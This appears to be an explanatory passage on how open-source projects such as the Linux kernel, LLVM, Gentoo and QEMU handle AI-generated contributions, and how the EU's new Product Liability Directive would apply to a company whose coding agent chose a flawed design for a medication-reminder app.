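Contributors to the Linux kernel add a "Signed-off-by" line to each change, certifying that they have the right to submit it. Under the kernel's guidance on coding assistants, an AI agent must not add that line. The person submitting the change has to review all the AI-generated code, sign it themselves and take full responsibility for it. A separate "Assisted-by" line records which tool they used.

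LLVM, a widely used collection of compiler tools, requires contributors to read and review everything a model has written before they ask anyone else to. The contributor counts as the author and should be able to answer questions about the work during review. North Carolina similarly expects engineers in responsible charge to be able to explain the work, though a volunteer contributor has no licence at stake. LLVM's maintainers also wanted to protect their own time, since a contributor who hasn't read the code leaves all the work of understanding it to the reviewer.

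Other projects refused such code. In 2024 Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned contributions made with AI tools, citing copyright, quality and ethical concerns. QEMU, which lets one kind of computer imitate another, decided in 2025 to decline AI-generated contributions. Its main reason was that contributors couldn't confidently certify the legal status of code a model produced.

None of these projects can reliably tell whether a person wrote a particular piece of code, so they all depend on contributors being honest. They can do little to punish a stranger beyond rejecting the change and refusing later ones. A reviewer can still ask a contributor why they chose, for example, a queue, and judge from the answer whether they understand the code.

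### The EU's new liability law

Companies that sell software in the EU face stricter rules under the new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that still covers older products. The new directive expressly counts software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or on the company's servers. Someone harmed by a defective product has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

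Suppose a company sells an app that reminds patients to take their medicine, and a coding agent designed it to store pending reminders only in memory. The server restarts, a night's reminders are lost, and a patient ends up in hospital. If a court finds that the app was defective, the company can't escape liability by showing that the agent chose the design or that a developer reviewed it carefully.

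Courts can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and may presume that the product was defective if it doesn't. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the patient to prove. A company that recorded why it kept reminders in memory will be better placed to respond than one that has to ask an agent to reconstruct the reason. However, a record showing that the company knew the risk could count against it.

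The directive covers death, injury, property damage and data loss. It excludes property that people use only for professional purposes, and any data they use for professional purposes, even if they also use it privately. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a customer who gets the same shipping email twice has no claim. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. But a company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable if a defect in that software makes the product defective.

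The claim is against the manufacturer, usually a company, so the directive doesn't make an employee who merged the code personally liable to the patient. The employer can still discipline or dismiss that employee for the agent's mistake, under its own rules and national employment law.

It is less clear whether the coding agent's provider would share the liability. The maker of a defective component is liable along with the manufacturer of the finished product. But the reminder app contains the agent's code rather than the agent itself, so the provider could argue that it supplied a tool, not a component. The app company might then have to rely on its contract with the provider to recover any of the money.
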